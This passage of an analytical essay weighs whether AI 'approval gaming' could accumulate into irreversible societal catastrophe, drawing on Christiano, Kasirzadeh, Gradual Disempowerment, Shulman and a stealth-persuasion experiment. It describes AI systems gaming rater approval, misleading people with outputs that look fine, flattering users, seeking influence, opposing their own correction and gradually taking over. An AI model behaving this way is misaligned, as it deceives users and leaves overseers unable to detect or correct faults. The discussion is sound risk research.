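Christiano considered a world full of safeguards, where any big change to government or infrastructure must happen in small steps over thousands of days. He thought AI could still cause huge trouble there, because the situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that humans couldn't understand. His mathematical guarantee for low-stakes settings doesn't rule this out, since it assumes training rewards the right thing.

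Approval gaming would explain why nobody catches the individual errors, but not why they add up, because a thousand misunderstood decisions could push in many different directions. Christiano, whose story is the main one the objection has to answer, conceded much of the objection in a later clarification. He wrote that he considered catastrophic versions of the story a form of misaligned power-seeking, which he thought was the main way the problem would become locked in. Without power-seeking, he expected AI's weakness at tasks that lack quick feedback, such as improving government, to be more of a missed opportunity than an existential risk.

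The concession is limited because power-seeking can itself begin with blind selection. If firms keep whichever AI systems earn the most money, systems that happen to gather customers, data and political favours will spread, even if nobody designed them to do so. Christiano said in the same discussion that he worried mostly about influence-seeking that arises through this general kind of selection. But once selection has produced a system that pursues influence, its misleading outputs are no longer unplanned errors, so a defender of the objection can call this a different problem.

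*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to disaster. On the "decisive" route, a sudden large event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. In it, convincing fakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Most of this harm comes from deliberate misuse of AI or from job losses. Unplanned approval gaming could produce only part of it, mainly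 the damage to public knowledge.

It could also contribute to what Kasirzadeh calls error cascades, in which one AI system's mistake grows as other systems build on it. Microsoft's Sydney chatbot is a mild example of a fault outliving the model that produced it. After Sydney became famous in 2023, accounts of its behaviour entered the training data of later models. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that even other companies' models could slip into Sydney's volatile personality after a few lines of prompting. Developers noticed, and now usually modify their models to prevent this. They would be less likely to notice a subtle error that spread in the same way.

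So approval gaming isn't enough to cause the catastrophe Kasirzadeh describes, but it could make it more likely. In the table, errors that add 4 points a year never cause a collapse by themselves, but they halve the size of the shock needed to cause one, compared with errors that add 1 point.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a catastrophe with a different main cause. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them productive, while one funded by oil can more easily ignore them. If AI does most of the work, companies and governments will depend on people much less. Those that keep humans in charge will tend to lose to those that don't, and the loss of human influence in one area will spread to others. For example, if a government taxed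 AI profits to pay everyone an income, its citizens would depend on it for their living, but it would no longer depend on them. Eventually people might be unable to command resources or influence events, even to meet their basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues say that this drift can happen even while each AI system meets its specification, so their catastrophe doesn't require any system to game approval or mislead anyone. Approval gaming wouldn't be enough to cause it either, because flattering users doesn't by itself replace a country's taxpayers. It could still make the drift harder to stop, since people who get most of their news and advice from agreeable AI systems may not realise how much influence they have lost. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right about the main cause, the catastrophe could happen even if the objection is entirely correct about approval gaming.

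### Would people undo the damage?

In the discussion below Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman, a researcher on risks from advanced AI, called intermediate scenarios, in which a society stays partly corrupted, unstable. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, he expected them to use it immediately to build better-aligned AI and to reverse most of the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks on sites like Facebook. If they had already lost the power to reverse such things, he expected them to lose nearly all control over the future. He could imagine an exception in which AI took over some countries while people kept control of others.

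Christiano didn't answer this comment directly, but his earlier ones in the thread suggest an answer. He partly agreed, since he expected the period of gradual drift to be short. But he expected that if people failed, they would still have solved enough of the problem to avoid obvious disasters until late. Suppose developers train AI to produce results that look acceptable on video. The AI won't let robots kill people, because viewers would object. Christiano thought the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, and that the facts revealing the problem would be too complicated for people to follow. If so, people wouldn't know to ask their AI to fix it.

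Another commenter pointed out that a somewhat aligned system might aim at the wrong thing when asked to improve alignment, in which case the plan would work only if people could check the system's solutions. This seems right. Shulman's argument is strong for faults that have already been identified. Anthropic, for instance, uses copies of Claude to grade its models for sycophancy and help reduce it. The argument is weaker for faults nobody has identified, especially if the AI doing the repairs learned from the same raters.

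The other half of Shulman's argument also looks weaker without power-seeking. He expected a society that couldn't reverse its errors to lose control almost completely, but blind errors don't push it toward that. Such a society might instead continue for decades with bad advice and poor institutions, as many have done.

Tobias Baumann described problems like those Christiano raises as "perennial issues" that advanced AI might make better or worse. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, gives an example that doesn't involve modern AI. American police departments used CompStat to track crime and judge officers' performance. One year, New York's reported crime rate was down by 80%, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was only about 40%. Police had been leaving crimes out of the records or misreporting them. People eventually caught this, and crime had still fallen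 a good deal. But Clarke finds it plausible that the pressure to improve the figures left cities less safe than they would otherwise have been.

Christiano replied to Baumann that machine learning largely consists of trying many things and doing more of what works, so it should make an old problem worse. He agreed that this wasn't a necessary feature of AI. Another commenter, Zvi Mowshowitz, took the same resemblance to the present more gloomily and asked whether Christiano's story simply described a gradual collapse already under way. Societies have survived the problem at its past strength, but that is little evidence of how they would cope with a much stronger version.

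Narayanan and Kapoor consider slow social harms from AI extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They point out that Kasirzadeh's account relies heavily on people such as cyberattackers, whereas they worry about AI amplifying society's existing problems through the ordinary course of capitalism. They compare this with the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions and inequality but also political movements that fought them.

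The comparison is reassuring as long as ordinary people keep some leverage. Factory workers could strike because the owners needed them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even history's worst regimes relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Institutions that ran on AI labour wouldn't face that limit. This is a serious reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, but it concerns how much work AI takes over, and would apply equally if every AI answer were honest.

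Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. count the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would counteract it. New technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. Jedlička therefore doubts that people would gradually lose power without resisting.

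People are more likely to resist losing work than to resist approval gaming, because they know when they have lost a job. Jedlička also stresses that people respond to a technology as they understand it, which may differ from what it does, so they might riot over a harmless system or grow fond of a damaging one. Resistance could also be disruptive itself. Jedlička thinks conflict provoked by the expectation of advanced AI could be among the most serious disruptions.

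### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Accounts of gradual harm often assume that small influences build up when AI repeats them every day. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a version of this assumption in a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

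| Treatment | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert chatbot achieved about a tenth as much in eight weeks as the open conversation did in one sitting. If its effect kept growing at the same rate, it would take about 20 months to catch up, but it might level off, like the harm in the first formula. A shift of one point could decide a close election. Even that result would be far from irreversible, because voters would normally get another election a few years later.

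Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes a similar contrast between experiments and ordinary life. In a UK AI Security Institute study of nearly 20,000 conversations, AI moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Yet Tadepalli finds no evidence that AI is persuading people on this scale outside such studies. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla suggest this is because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. However, the lack of evidence is less reassuring about unplanned influence than about political campaigns. Journalists can investigate a campaign's staff and budget, but a habit shared by every popular chatbot has neither, and it leaves few unaffected people for comparison.

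The experiment supports the objection, but its chatbot argued against what people already believed, while training on approval tends to reward agreement. In Cheng's experiments, a single sycophantic exchange left people considerably more certain that they were right in a quarrel. Whatever made Velez's participants hard to persuade may do little to protect people from a chatbot that takes their side.

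People also tend to have opinions about economic policy before they talk to a chatbot. Most have no opinion about the right dose of an unfamiliar medicine or whether a piece of code is secure, so they have less reason to resist a wrong answer. But the researchers' chatbot was meant to change minds. Approval gaming is directed only at getting a good rating, so it could go on for years without changing people's politics. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can't easily argue people out of their views in passing, but much weaker evidence about errors that people welcome or can't judge.

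### What could make the harm irreversible?

Clarke lists five ways in which a society could get stuck with AI systems that pursue poor proxies. People who stop using the systems can lose out to competitors, those who profit from them can lobby against regulation, and it may be unclear whether the systems do more harm than good. Clarke expects these three mostly to delay repair. His case for permanent damage rests on the other two, which are people's dependence on the systems and opposition from the systems themselves. Uncaught errors would probably become irreversible only if they pushed in a common direction, damaged the means of correction, or persisted in systems that people can't do without.

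Small errors add up much faster when they point the same way. If a thousand errors each shift some outcome by 0.1%, they typically shift it by about 3% in total when their directions are random, but by 100% when they all push in one direction. Because raters have similar tastes, blind selection can give models a shared style, such as sounding confident, but it is less likely to make them push users towards the same opinions. A chatbot that agrees with everyone tells one user that taxes are too high and the next that they are too low. The clearest exception is trust in AI, since Cheng's participants trusted the sycophantic model more. Whatever the subject, training on approval may favour answers that make people readier to rely on the model next time. Blind selection could therefore push society steadily towards relying on AI, even though its other errors partly cancel out.

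Errors could also damage the means of correction. Clarke gives the modest example of an AI police service that tries to minimise complaints before the end of each day. It might discourage complaints by giving better protection to people who don't complain. It wouldn't spend years on advertisements to convince the public that complaining is useless, because that wouldn't reduce complaints by the end of the day. Blind selection can reward only what improves the score during the period that training measures, so on its own it should produce many small obstructions and few large ones. The small ones could still add up if every agency had them. A sustained attack on courts, journalists or regulators would more likely need an AI that plans over years, or people who profit from the fault. Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying the US government while regulators were trying to introduce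 new rules in 2019.

Dependence can make even a known fault impractical to remove. Clarke asks what would happen if research showed that using electricity would eventually make the future worse. People would look for ways to modify the grid and would dispute the research, but they would be very unlikely to give up electricity. Something similar may have happened with farming, which arguably made the average person less healthy for thousands of years. Communities couldn't go back to hunting and gathering, because their populations had grown and they had lost many of the skills. If AI replaced most doctors, medical schools might close, and people would lose the skills to take over again. Such dependence comes mainly from AI being useful and cheap, not from blind selection. A hospital that can't do without AI can still replace a faulty model with a better one, if a better one exists and somebody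 can recognise it. But approval gaming could prevent people from recognising the better model. If the hospital chose the model whose diagnoses its few remaining doctors found most convincing, it might replace one faulty model with another.
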